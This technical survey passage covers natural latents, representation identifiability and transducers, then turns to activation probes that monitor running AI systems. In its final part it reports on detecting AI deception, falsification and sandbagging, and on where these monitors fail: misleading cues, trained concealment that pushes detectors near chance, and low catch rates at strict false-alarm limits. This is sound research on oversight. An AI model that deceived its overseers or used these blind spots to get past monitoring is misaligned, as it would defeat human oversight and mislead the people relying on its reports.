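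Comparing the bound with a disagreement rate requires converting entropy into a probability of error. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* (2024) cautions that a low conditional entropy may or may not imply that some function gives the latent correctly with high probability. If the latent has finitely many values, a standard inequality shows that the best guess is wrong with probability at most half the conditional entropy in bits. A bound of 0.12 bits therefore limits the error rate to 6 per cent. In the coin example, someone who knows the bias and guesses the median is wrong about 1.3 per cent of the time, though the error rate is nearly 50 per cent for an exactly fair coin.

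With approximate natural latents, the theorem covers every learner but only typical inputs, so a change in the input distribution can make the guarantee useless. If a mint produces only coins with biases between 0.47 and 0.53, no bias is more than about 17 times as likely as Carol assumed. The density-ratio bound then allows an average redundancy error as high as 17 × 0.058, or about 1 bit, which is the most uncertainty a two-valued variable can have.

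The bound also depends on how the data is divided, because in the proven version for many observations, the error grows with their number. For 1,000 rolls of a biased die, Wentworth and Lorell therefore recommend treating the first 500 as one observation and the last 500 as another, which gives a much better bound than treating each roll separately.

### Tiny mixtures

The bound allows for errors in mediation and redundancy, but it still assumes that Alice and Bob give exactly the same probabilities to the observations. Many identifiability results make the same assumption, since they concern when matching predictions imply matching representations. Two separately trained learners will hardly ever match exactly, and *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) shows that a small KL divergence between their predictions does not guarantee a similarly small difference between their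 natural latents.

Suppose Alice and Bob are predicting what happens on a communication line. X₁ is a random message of a million bits, and X₂ is the million bits that arrive at the other end. Alice is almost certain that the line works, so she expects X₂ to be identical to X₁. Bob is almost certain that it is broken, so he expects X₂ to be random and unrelated to X₁. Each gives the other's view a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰, about one in 10¹⁵.

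When the message arrives intact, Alice gave that outcome about 2⁵⁰ times the probability that Bob did. When it arrives scrambled, the ratio is reversed. The KL divergence, an average of the logarithm of this ratio, is therefore about 50 bits in each direction, which seems small for observations of a million bits each.

Alice's natural latent is the message. It mediates exactly, and X₂ fails to reveal it only if the line is broken, so her redundancy error is about 1,000,000 × 2⁻⁵⁰ bits, or roughly a billionth of a bit. Bob's natural latent is empty, because X₁ and X₂ share almost no information in his model. His mediation error is also about a billionth of a bit. Both latents are very nearly natural, but Alice's contains a million bits of information about the message and Bob's contains none.

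For a line that carries n bits and a mixing probability of 2⁻ᵐ, the errors in the latents are about n × 2⁻ᵐ, the divergence is about m, and the latents differ by n bits. With suitably large n and m, the latents can be as close to natural as one likes while the gap between them grows exponentially compared with the divergence, so no bound proportional to the divergence can hold.

This counterexample is less worrying for someone who tests learners on ordinary data, because comparing Alice's and Bob's predictions on typical messages would show at once that they disagree. A single use of the line is enough to tell their distributions apart, since the message either arrives intact or doesn't. Fifty bits of divergence corresponds to odds of about 10¹⁵ to 1. The divergence is finite only because Alice and Bob each allow that tiny chance of being wrong. If they were completely certain, it would be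 infinite.

A small change to the example makes the disagreement harder to detect. Suppose the line is idle 99.9 per cent of the time and Alice and Bob can both tell when it is. They make identical predictions while it is idle and differ as before when a message comes through. The divergence falls to 0.05 bits, a thousandth of what it was, but the latents still differ by an average of 1,000 bits. Because the latents agree 99.9 per cent of the time, most random samples reveal no difference, and an average-case measure of agreement would be very high despite the large gap in information.

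Some readers of *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* questioned whether the result is a defect. A short report of a decisive experiment can lead researchers to replace their whole theory of how the brain works and its concepts, so a small update should be able to change a learner's abstractions. Another objection is that a realistic learner in Alice's position would keep two hypotheses, one for a working line and one for a broken line, each with its own latent, instead of deriving one latent from the whole mixture. Alice and Bob would then share both sets of concepts and differ only in which set they thought applied. Both objections give reasons to doubt that ordinary differences in training data would produce such an extreme gap, though neither restores the theorem.

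### Proposed repairs

*Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* proposes three ways round the problem.

One possible repair is to replace the KL divergence with another measure of how far apart two distributions are. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, for example, measures how much a single sample reveals about which of two distributions it came from, and can never exceed 1 bit. For Alice and Bob on the busy line it is almost exactly 1 bit, so their predictions would not count as nearly identical. On the idle line, though, it is only about 0.001 bits, while the latents still differ by 1,000 bits. This repair would therefore also need a different measure of the gap between latents, such as the share of inputs on which they differ. It would also give up the KL divergence's good fit with the rest of information theory and with the thermodynamic methods that the researchers hope to use later.

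Another proposal is to choose the latent more carefully. *Calculating natural latents via resampling* describes a general construction that draws a fresh value of each observation from its distribution given the others and uses the fresh values as the latent. The result usually contains the message for Alice, while for Bob it is usually random noise, with a tiny chance of containing the message. Alice and Bob therefore disagree about which values of the latent will occur, and their two latents still differ by about a million bits in how much they reveal. But if they consider the same value of the latent, their conclusions about the observations differ by only about 100 bits on average.

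In July 2024 the researchers added a proof that this kind of agreement holds in general. They called the bound mediocre because it includes a factor of the number of observations, which is tolerable for two or three observations but not for thousands.

The remaining proposal is to stop comparing the learners' own distributions and instead assume that the environment has a single true distribution, and that both learners look for latents that are natural under it, as far as they can tell from limited data. This assumption provides the shared distribution that the theorem needs, but someone would still have to show that each learner's latent is natural under a distribution that neither can fully observe.

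None of this existed when the 2025 theorem appeared. In the discussion that followed, its authors accepted that the theorem is not always robust when learners agree only approximately on the observables. They pointed to a version for idealised learners that consider every computable hypothesis, but a reader replied that this version seems to require both learners to see the same data. Another reader explained that, under a robust theorem, if an AI system predicted some part of the world only slightly better than people do, its internal variables for that part would have to map approximately onto human ones.

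Without such a theorem, evaluators who measure two networks' predictions can't apply the guarantee directly, because they can show only that the predictions are close. One author also warned that anyone who tries to apply the work directly to language models is probably deeply confused. The work is currently useful for identifying conditions under which concepts must be shared, rather than for certifying particular systems.

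### From stochastic to deterministic latents

The redundancy condition has two versions. The guarantee about Bob's latent requires the stricter one, in which each observation (almost) determines the latent. Such a latent is called deterministic. A stochastic natural latent only has to satisfy the weaker version, in which someone who has seen either observation learns (almost) nothing more about the latent from the other.

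A reader of *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (2025), where ∃ means "there exists", gave the example of a cold bathroom, where the temperature affects both whether the mirror is foggy and whether you have goosebumps. Suppose both depend on almost the same temperature threshold. Once you have looked at the mirror, checking for goosebumps gives you almost no more information about the temperature, and vice versa. You still don't know the exact temperature, so the temperature is a stochastic natural latent but not a deterministic one. Whether the temperature is above or below the threshold is a deterministic natural latent, because either observation is almost enough to determine it.

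When the conditions hold exactly, a deterministic natural latent exists whenever a stochastic one does. The possible pairs of observations divide into separate blocks, and the two observations are independent within each block. The block a pair belongs to is a deterministic natural latent, and a stochastic one can differ from it only by adding irrelevant noise, such as the result of an unrelated coin toss. It is harder to determine whether something similar is true when the conditions hold only approximately. A proof that it is would be useful because stochastic latents are easier to test for in data, while deterministic latents give the stronger guarantee. In April 2025, *$500 Bounty Problem* offered a reward for such a proof.

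That August, *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* presented a proof with three main steps. The proof first resampled the latent from one observation, so that one of the redundancy conditions held exactly. It then took a latent for which reducing any of the three errors would increase another. Finally, it showed that certain values of this latent gave identical predictions and could be merged, which left a deterministic latent. The errors seemed to grow by a factor of at most 9.

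Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood showed that the first step was wrong, because resampling can increase the errors by more than the proof allowed. At the end of October, Lorell proved that if one measures errors by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, no error after resampling exceeds five times the sum of the original errors. This didn't settle the original question about the KL divergence.

*Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (2026) looked at simple candidates available for any pair of observations. A constant has no redundancy error, and its mediation error is the mutual information between the observations. A copy of one observation mediates exactly, and its redundancy error is the uncertainty about that observation given the other. At least one of these works well if the observations are nearly unrelated or nearly identical. But the error bound they give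 depends only on the observations, so it isn't always small when a good stochastic latent exists.

In August 2026 Lorell announced a new proof, after about a month of work with large language models. It is written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. For any two observations with finitely many possible values, the theorem guarantees a deterministic latent such that

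total deterministic error ≤ C × total stochastic error of any latent,

where each total adds the mediation error and the two redundancy errors. The proof gives C = 1,771. Lorell did not publish a version in prose and described the proof as unfit for human readers. Since a proof checker can't tell whether a formal statement expresses what people meant, it helps that another researcher had independently written a formal version of the conjecture and found that the new proof, with a little extra code, established that version too.

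Later machine-checked proofs reduced C to 698 and then to 96. Numerical experiments had suggested that the smallest possible value was about 1.84, but a later claimed lower bound is 1.948. Another proof extends the theorem to any number of observations, with a bound that depends on how many there are.

A stronger form of the conjecture, which would have required the deterministic latent to mediate at least as well as the stochastic one, is false. Suppose that Y is a noisy copy of a fair bit X, and that a stochastic latent reveals X one time in a million and is otherwise blank. This latent explains slightly more of the connection between X and Y than a constant does, and its redundancy error is tiny. A deterministic latent can't reveal X only occasionally, so to explain more than a constant does, it has to distinguish some combinations of X and Y every time, which makes its redundancy error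 at least a million times as large.

The size of C determines whether the theorem has any practical use. Guaranteeing a total deterministic error of at most 0.1 bits requires a stochastic latent with a total error below about 0.00006 bits if C is 1,771, or about 0.001 bits if C is 96. The theorem also proves only that a suitable deterministic latent exists and doesn't give a practical way to find it.

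### How small the errors can be

*Approximate natural latents have exact prices* (2026) calculates how close to natural a stochastic latent can be. It imagines Alice and Bob watching a room through different cameras, with a latent Λ that describes what is in the room. The redundancy error for each camera is what the other camera would add about Λ. For any two observations and any latent,

sum of the redundancy errors = information in Λ about both feeds − information the feeds share + mediation error.

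Any latent that fully explains the connection between the feeds must contain at least as much information about them as they share, and usually more. For example, *Two classical answers to what do two variables share* gives 0.531 bits of shared information for a fair bit and a copy with 10 per cent of its values flipped, but 0.873 bits for the simplest latent that fully explains their connection. By the formula, the 0.342-bit difference must appear as redundancy error.

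The smallest possible errors have a simple form when the two observations are jointly Gaussian (roughly, when they follow a two-dimensional bell curve). If their correlation is ρ and the latent leaves a correlation of r unexplained, the larger of the two redundancy errors is at least ½ log₂((1 + ρ)/(1 + r)) bits. The table gives values from this formula. Its last column shows the best compromise, where the redundancy and mediation errors are equal.

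| Correlation | Information shared | Redundancy error per camera with full mediation | Smallest possible value of the largest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.03 bits | 0.13 bits | 0.02 bits |
| 0.8 | 0.74 bits | 0.42 bits | 0.16 bits |
| 0.99 | 2.83 bits | 0.50 bits | 0.21 bits |

As the feeds become more alike, the redundancy error of a complete explanation rises towards half a bit, then drops to zero when they are identical. Allowing a little mediation error substantially reduces the redundancy error. At a correlation of 0.8, leaving 0.05 of the 0.74 shared bits unexplained reduces it from 0.42 to 0.26 bits.

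The half-bit also appears in repeated trials. Suppose Alice and Bob each see a long run of flips of the same biased coin. Adding Bob's run to Alice's doubles her data, which halves the variance of her estimate of the bias and so gives her half a bit more information about it, however long the runs are. The exact bias therefore never becomes a perfectly shared concept, although half a bit is a smaller fraction of the total information about the bias when the runs are longer. The median in Carol's example comes much closer to being perfectly shared because it discards nearly all the detail on which the two runs differ.

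The stochastic-to-deterministic theorem is still far from useful for noisy measurements. For two finely digitised readings with a correlation of 0.99, the minimum total stochastic error is about 0.6 bits. With C at 96, the theorem guarantees a deterministic latent with a total error of at most about 59 bits, whereas a constant latent already achieves 2.8 bits. For this pair, the theorem would improve on a constant latent only if C were below about 4.6, which the numerical experiments suggest is possible but nobody has proved.

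## When matching predictions imply matching representations

The natural latents theorem guarantees that a learner with matching predictions has certain information, but not that it encodes it in a recognisable way. Identifiability theory, which studies which changes to a model's representations leave its predictions the same, gives a stronger result for a narrower class of learners. For the last layer of many classifiers and language models, the only such changes are invertible linear maps, which can rotate, stretch or skew a representation but can always be undone. This holds when two models' predictions are exactly equal. When they are only close, the conclusion depends on how one measures closeness.

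### Exactly equal predictions

A language model or classifier typically ends in the same way. It turns an input x into an embedding f(x), which here means the list of M numbers in its last layer. It also has an unembedding g(y), another list of M numbers, for each label y, which may be a class or a possible next token. The model's score for a label, called a logit, is the inner product f(x)·g(y), and it turns these scores into probabilities:

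p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′)),

where the sum runs over all labels y′. The networks that compute f and g can have any design.

*On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (2020) gives a theorem about two such models that have the same labels and the same M, and that give every label the same probability on every input. If one of them satisfies a diversity condition, its embedding f is related to the other model's embedding f′ by an invertible matrix A, so that f(x) = A f′(x) for every input x. This condition requires the differences between embeddings and the differences between unembeddings to each span all M dimensions.

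The proof compares each label with a reference label, such as "candle".

1. The log-odds of "apple" against "candle" are f(x)·(g(apple) − g(candle)), because the sum in the denominator cancels.
2. The two models give the same probabilities, so they also give the same log-odds.
3. By the diversity condition, there are M labels whose differences from "candle" point in independent directions. Their log-odds give M equations, which determine the M numbers in f(x) as a linear function of f′(x).

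This function is invertible because otherwise the first model's embeddings couldn't span all M dimensions.

*All or None* (2024) gives an example in which the diversity condition fails. Three labels have the unembeddings (1, 0), (1, 1) and (1, −1). The first number of an embedding adds the same amount to all three scores, so it has no effect on the probabilities. Two models can therefore make identical predictions even if their embeddings differ arbitrarily in that number. The condition is less likely to fail when there are many labels. The language model GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and far fewer dimensions, so Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues expect it to satisfy the condition easily (*When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, 2025).

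When the theorem applies, linear probes can read the same information from both models' last layers, although each model may need its own probe. Distances between representations can still differ, because the linear map from one layer to the other may stretch some directions more than others. Two models with identical predictions can therefore have different nearest neighbours and a low CKA score.

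The proof also works on one input at a time, and A depends only on the unembeddings. If two models' predictions match on ordinary fruit but not on wax fruit, the equation holds only for the ordinary fruit.

The theorem covers only the last layer. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) claims a similar but approximate result for earlier layers, up to rigid transformations such as rotations. The result assumes that the network's outputs are themselves identifiable, for example because training has found the single best function.

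### Nearly equal predictions, unrelated embeddings

Nielsen and colleagues proved that a small average KL divergence between two models' predictions does not guarantee that their embeddings are similar. Natural latents have the same weakness under tiny mixtures.

A simplified version of their construction uses arrows in a plane, so M is 2. In the first model, the unembeddings of "pear", "apple", "candle" and "orange" are arrows of length ρ pointing north, west, south and east. Each picture's embedding is an arrow of length 1 in the direction of its correct label's unembedding. The second model swaps the unembeddings of "apple" and "candle", so that "apple" points south and "candle" points west, and turns the embeddings of apple and candle pictures to match.

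No linear map turns one set of embeddings into the other. Pears still point north and oranges still point east, and a linear map that keeps those two directions fixed also keeps west fixed. But apples have moved from west to south.

The predictions become nearly equal when the unembeddings are long. If ρ is 10, both models give "pear" a probability of 99.99 per cent for a picture of a pear. The first model gives "apple" a probability of about 1 in 22,000 and "candle" about 1 in 500 million, and the second swaps these two probabilities. The KL divergence is still less than 0.001, because it weights each label by its probability and both of these labels are very unlikely. As ρ grows, the divergence goes to zero on every picture, but the embeddings do not change.

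The general theorem holds for any M of at least 2, as long as there are more labels than dimensions. The researchers also simulated pairs of models with two-dimensional embeddings and measured the mean canonical correlation, which is 1 if a linear map relates the embeddings exactly and 0 if they have no linear relationship.

| Length of the unembeddings (ρ) | KL divergence | Mean canonical correlation |
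|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8866 | 0.0006 |
| 6 | 0.2230 | 0.0007 |
| 9 | 0.0369 | 0.0004 |
| 12 | 0.0055 | 0.0006 |
| 15 | 0.0008 | 0.0008 |
| 18 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 |

The two models in each pair always predict the same label, so their disagreement rate is zero under any input distribution. Therefore, even worst-case agreement on labels doesn't guarantee that a linear map relates two models' representations.

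If each training input has a single correct label, two models can both get arbitrarily close to a perfect training loss and still have unrelated embeddings.

### A distance that counts unlikely labels

To get a guarantee, Nielsen and colleagues use a stricter distance, the log-likelihood variance distance, which counts differences on unlikely labels as fully as differences on likely ones. Let y₀ be a reference label, and let s(y) be the standard deviation, over inputs, of the log-odds log p(y | x) − log p(y₀ | x). Write p′ and s′ for the same quantities in the second model. The main part of the distance is

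the maximum over labels y of the standard deviation over inputs x of [log p(y | x)/s(y) − log p′(y | x)/s′(y)].

The distance also takes into account

- the same standard deviation for the reference label's log-probabilities, scaled by s(y) and s′(y)
- the corresponding quantities with the roles of inputs and labels exchanged
- the differences between the two models' scales, with a very small weight.

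The distance is the largest of these terms. In the simulated pairs, it stayed at about 1.32 for every ρ, so it reflected the difference that the KL divergence did not.

If the distance is at most ε, the dissimilarity of the two models' representations is at most 2Mε. To calculate the dissimilarity, one writes each embedding as M log-odds, rescales each to a standard deviation of 1, and finds M pairs of directions along which the two models vary together as much as possible. The dissimilarity is 1 minus the average covariance over those pairs. The bound has a factor of 2 because each log-odds is the difference of two log-probabilities, each of which can contribute ε, and a factor of M because M log-odds are combined.

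Because the distance takes a maximum over labels, the models must match on every label it includes, however rarely that label is correct. But the standard deviation for each label is an average over the input distribution. If the scaled log-probabilities differ by 10 on one picture in a million and agree on all the others, the standard deviation is only about 0.01. For M = 2, the embeddings' dissimilarity is then at most about 0.04, although the models differ completely on that picture. The exchanged terms include a maximum over inputs, but only over a chosen set, which can leave that picture out. The dissimilarity is also an average over inputs and directions. The guarantee is therefore worst-case over labels and over all models that meet its conditions, but average-case over inputs.

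The bound is also very demanding in high dimensions. The dissimilarity can never exceed 1, so the bound is informative only if ε is below 1/(2M). This threshold is 0.25 for two dimensions but 0.0005 for 1,000. At a distance of 0.0005, the two models' log-odds would have a correlation of at least 0.9999995 for every label in the comparison.

A simpler alternative is the logit distance, the root-mean-square difference between two models' logits over the input distribution. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, proved that a small logit distance guarantees a high mean canonical correlation. How small it has to be depends on how much the logits vary in their least variable direction. This guarantee also applies only to an average over inputs.

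They also asked whether the KL divergence would be enough if neither model ever gave a label a probability below some floor τ. In that case,

(logit distance)² ≤ 4(log τ)²/τ × KL divergence.

With 50,000 tokens, τ can be at most 1/50,000, so the factor in front of the KL divergence is at least 23 million. A divergence of 0.0001 would only limit the squared logit distance to about 2,300. Apart from logarithmic terms, no better dependence on τ is possible, even with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, one of the proposed repairs for natural latents.

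This matters for distillation, in which developers train one model, the student, to copy the outputs of another, the teacher, usually by minimising the KL divergence. In experiments on synthetic data and photographs, students trained to match the teacher's logits instead kept more of its linear structure. On one set of images, linear probes could recover several concepts from the student that matched logits but did very badly on the one trained with the KL divergence, even though that student closely matched the teacher's predictions.

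### What trained networks do

The arrow construction shows that models with close predictions can have unrelated embeddings, but not how often training produces such models. Nielsen and colleagues therefore trained the same classifier ten times on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, changing only the random seed. The embeddings had two dimensions, so the researchers could plot them.

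Photographs of the same class formed clusters. Cars were next to trucks and cats next to dogs in all ten runs, but aeroplanes were next to birds in only five. In four others, frogs came between them. The researchers suggest that separating very similar classes would harm performance, whereas other classes can go in several equally good places.

Two of the runs had almost the same loss on test photographs, 1.19 and 1.18, but the mean canonical correlation between their embeddings was only 0.55. In one run the trucks lay between the cars and the ships, and in the other between the cars and the horses.

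The rearranged clusters resemble the construction, but the predictions in these two runs were not close. Their KL divergence was about 1.1, higher than in any row of the table. The experiment therefore shows that trained networks with equally good performance can have quite different representations, but not that this can happen when their predictions nearly match. Two dimensions also leave little room to put each class near all the classes it resembles, so the rearrangement may be less common in networks with hundreds of dimensions.

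A synthetic experiment gave more support for convergence. Its inputs were points in a plane, labelled according to their direction from the centre. The researchers trained networks with 16 to 256 units per layer, using 20 random seeds for each width, and kept those with more than 90 per cent accuracy. As width increased, the networks' predictions became closer under the stricter distance, their representations became more similar, and both measures varied less from pair to pair. Nielsen and colleagues note that *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* also reported that larger models and datasets brought representations closer to a linear match.

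This trend is about typical training runs of one simple design on one task. The accuracy requirement also excluded more of the narrow networks, particularly with many classes. With 18 classes, only 10 of the 20 networks of width 64 met the requirement.

The bound contributed little to these findings. In two dimensions it applies only when the distance is below 0.25, but the distance between the two CIFAR-10 runs was about 1.55, and many synthetic pairs were also too far apart. Where the bound did apply, it was very loose. When the researchers added noise to a constructed model's embeddings until the distance reached 0.25, the dissimilarity stayed below 0.1, although the bound allowed values up to 1. The evidence that wider networks are more alike therefore comes from measuring a sample of them.

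### Matching responses to every intervention

If two systems respond alike to every possible input, an evaluator might hope that they must also work alike inside. Cifuentes (2026), in *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers*, studied this question for transducers, which are systems with hidden states that receive an action at each step, produce an output and move to a new state, possibly at random. A transducer's interface gives the probability of each sequence of outputs for each sequence of actions. Cifuentes uses transducers to represent mathematically the world models that a neural network might contain.

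One of Cifuentes's examples is a two-state transducer that alternates between outputting 0 and 1 as long as the action is "continue", and pauses the alternation for a step when the action is "stay". A four-state version can have the same interface, and merging its states in pairs gives the two-state version. Cifuentes counts one transducer as approximately reducible to another if merging the first one's states gives the second with a small error. For every state and action, the probabilities of the next output and merged state must match to within δ, where the largest possible error is 1.

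In general, transducers with identical interfaces need not share structure. Cifuentes constructed a simple interface that different transducers implement so differently that, for any δ below 1, none of them is a common core to which all the others reduce. Agreement on every sequence of interventions therefore doesn't guarantee shared structure without some restriction on how the systems work.

Linear transducers are one such restriction. Their hidden state is a vector, each combination of action and output changes it by a linear map, and another linear map converts the vector into a probability. For a given interface, the smallest linear transducers are the same up to an invertible linear map, which resembles the result for embeddings. An approximate version holds when behaviour differs slightly. Suppose an interface needs only finitely many dimensions, and another interface differs from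 it by at most ε on every sequence of actions. If ε is small enough, the second interface's smallest linear transducer reduces to the first's with an error of at most 2Γε, where Γ depends only on the first interface. The theorem doesn't give a uniform bound for larger linear transducers, which may contain redundant structure.

Another restriction is to predictive transducers, whose hidden state contains no information about the future beyond what past actions and outputs already reveal. Each interface again has a unique smallest predictive transducer, but this transducer can change abruptly when the interface changes slightly. Cifuentes gives a series of interfaces that differ from a fixed one by only 2⁻ⁿ, yet the error of any reduction stays at 1/2 or more. This happens because the two systems behave quite differently after a very unlikely history. The history's low probability makes the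 interfaces close, but each system still needs a state for it.

To restore the guarantee, Cifuentes compares the two systems' predictions after every history, giving unlikely histories as much weight as likely ones. Let Δ be the smallest difference between any two states' predictions in the first system's smallest version. If the two systems' predictions differ by at most ε after every history, and ε is less than Δ/2, then the second system reduces to the first with an error of at most ε. In an example with three states, Δ is 1/6, so the guarantee applies when ε is below 1/12.

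The repair resembles the stricter distance for embeddings, which gives unlikely labels more weight, but it goes further because it covers every history instead of averaging over inputs. It is therefore much harder to check, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^47 histories of ten tokens. If one system gives a history nonzero probability and the other gives it zero, the distance is automatically 1.

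Applying these theorems to neural networks also requires evidence that the networks contain such transducers. Cifuentes cites experiments that found signs of predictive transducers in transformers, the type of network behind most language models, but he knows of none that found linear transducers. He proposes training networks on data from known linear transducers and looking for those transducers inside the networks.

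## Judging agreement for monitoring a running system

A monitor is a check that runs while a system is in use and flags some of its inputs, outputs or internal states. It needs much less agreement than the theorems about whole representations are meant to establish. A monitor for lies only has to recognise one concept inside the model, and it can be useful even if it misses some cases. How many it can miss depends on how much harm each miss does and why the misses happen.

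### From labelled examples to alarms

Many monitors are probes, the simple classifiers that researchers train on a network's activations. Building one takes three steps.

1. The developers collect examples and label each one, for instance as "dishonest" or "honest".
2. They run the examples through the model, record the activations h at one layer, and fit a direction w and a number b so that the score w·h + b is high for dishonest examples and low for honest ones.
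3. They choose a threshold, and the monitor flags everything that scores above it.

A probe on a language model can score the activations at every token, so the developers also have to combine the scores, perhaps by averaging them over the whole text or by taking the highest. Running a probe takes very little extra compute because the model computes the activations anyway.

Researchers usually report a probe's AUROC, the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. Chance is 0.5 and perfect separation is 1. The choice of direction strongly affects AUROC. The simplest direction runs from the average of one class to the average of the other, but ignores how much examples vary within each class. If apples and pears differ on average in both weight and roundness, but weight varies widely within each kind of fruit, this direction relies too much on weight.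 Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested probes for truthfulness and sentiment in three language models. Probes that corrected for variation within each class had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the simplest direction.

### A million transcripts

Suppose a supermarket's chat assistant produces a million transcripts and promises a refund the shop doesn't owe in 100 of them. A monitor flags 95 per cent of these bad transcripts and 1 per cent of the others. It catches 95, misses 5 and raises about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than 1 in 100 of the flagged transcripts are bad.

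A high AUROC doesn't guarantee results this good. AUROC is the detection rate averaged over all false-alarm rates from 0 to 100 per cent, but an operator who can tolerate false alarms on only 1 per cent of transcripts uses only the lowest hundredth of that range. A probe that detects nothing at false-alarm rates below 1 per cent and everything above that has an AUROC of 0.99.

Real probes have a milder version of the problem. *AgentDecept* (2026) describes a probe for detecting falsification by AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with software tools. The probe reads the activations of one language model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it replays the agents' transcripts. On transcripts from Gemini agents, its AUROC was 0.979. With false alarms on 2 per cent of neutral turns, it caught 56.8 per cent of the transcripts that contained falsification. At 1 per cent, it caught only 18.9 per cent, so the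 supermarket would miss 81 of its 100 bad transcripts. Because the 1 per cent rate is per turn, a transcript of 20 neutral turns would also have an 18 per cent chance of at least one false alarm if the turns were independent.

### Whether the concept matches the label

For every monitor, the concept that the probe detects in the model must cover the same cases as the human label. If the probe is transferred to another model, both models must also encode the concept similarly. The second condition can hold without the first. If a probe for lies actually detects disobedience, and two models encode disobedience similarly, the probe will transfer well but be wrong about lies in both.

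*Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2025) reported catching at least 96 per cent of deceptive answers at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. Cooney, Africa and Irving repeated the work in *Did you lie?* (2026) and found a discrepancy in the published code that set the threshold. When they corrected it, the detection rate fell to 73.2 per cent. In the supermarket's case, that would mean 27 misses instead of 4.

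The training data make it hard to tell what such a probe has learned. One of the Goldowsky-Dill probes was trained on true scientific statements, each appearing once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to be dishonest, so the label depended on the instruction and not on whether the statement was true.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested this probe and seven earlier ones on language models playing characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther. The Goldowsky-Dill probe had an AUROC of 0.862 when the true answers came from an ordinary assistant and the false ones from the characters. In that test, a probe can succeed by recognising the character's instructions. When the researchers placed both kinds of answer after the same instructions, the AUROC fell to 0.438, slightly worse than guessing.

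In another test, the probe compared two answers to questions such as 7 + 6, where the prompt specified square brackets. One answer was correct but in round brackets, and the other was wrong but in square brackets. The probe rated the wrong answer as more honest in 83 per cent of comparisons, so it seems to have treated following instructions as a sign of honesty.

To correct this, von Klinski and colleagues trained a new probe on data that included instructions to answer wrongly. Its AUROC with shared instructions was 0.976, which is encouraging. But on the model Gemma 4, one of the earlier probes passed all three of their tests for misleading cues and still had an AUROC of only 0.171 with shared instructions, so there are probably other misleading cues that nobody has identified.

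People can also disagree about which statements to label as lies. Von Klinski and colleagues count a role-playing model's statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant. This definition suits an owner who wants to keep false claims away from users, but it would cause false alarms for a publisher whose customers ask for stories about flat-earthers.

Probes can also fail on kinds of deception absent from their training data. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) reports that a probe trained on other data had AUROCs of 0.874 and 0.706 on two insider trading tests and 0.606 on sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). Probes trained directly on each test reached 0.936, 0.950 and 0.869, so the models contained the information, but the original probe used the wrong direction. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) recommends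 separate probes for separate kinds of deception. On one dataset, a matched probe raised the score from 0.374 to 0.697, which is still far from reliable.

Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models to conceal something, checked in the models' written reasoning that the models held the beliefs they denied, and then tested detectors on them. Detectors based on activations or output probabilities had a median balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on lies and on honest answers) of 0.81 to 0.85 when the original models lied because a prompt told them to. On the trained models it was 0.50 to 0.65, where 0.50 is chance. Prompted lies are easy to collect, but they seem to be a poor guide to lies that come from training. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack the confidently labelled examples of strategic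 deception needed to evaluate any detector properly.

### High-stakes conversations

Some concepts are easier to label. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) built probes to detect conversations in which a language model's output could lead to serious harm, such as those about medical problems. They trained the probes on conversations written and labelled by GPT-4o, using activations from one layer of Llama 3.3 70B, and tested them on six other datasets, most of which were real text. The probes' mean AUROC was above 0.91, similar to that of medium-sized language models used as monitors, and they used about a millionth of the computation. At a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, the best probe caught 43 per cent of high-stakes conversations and the best language model caught 55 per cent.

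GPT-4o also labelled the test data, so the probes might have learned its concept of high stakes instead of a human one. People who checked its labels agreed with them substantially, sometimes more than they agreed with one another. But the results measure agreement on fairly clear cases, because the researchers removed the conversations that GPT-4o had labelled ambiguous, where a model's concept and a person's are most likely to differ.

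Hand-written prompts exposed some differences. The probe flagged a question about collecting a food delivery through an emergency exit, but not when the researchers removed the word "emergency". Jokes could lower the probe's score for a dangerous request. Training on as few as 32 additional labelled examples from the intended setting improved the probes, which helps an owner who can find and label some of the monitor's mistakes.

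### Changed inputs in production

Google DeepMind has used probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in versions of Gemini that the public uses. Kramár, Engels and colleagues describe the tests behind this work in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). They set each threshold by minimising a weighted average of the error rates, in which a false alarm on an ordinary request counted ten times as much as a miss. The table compares a simple linear probe, the probe they selected for further tests, and Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted to act as a monitor.

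| | Linear probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short harmful requests missed | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Harmful conversations of several turns missed | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Harmful requests in very long prompts missed | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Very long harmless prompts flagged | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Weighted average of all errors | 6.2% | 2.6% | 2.0% |

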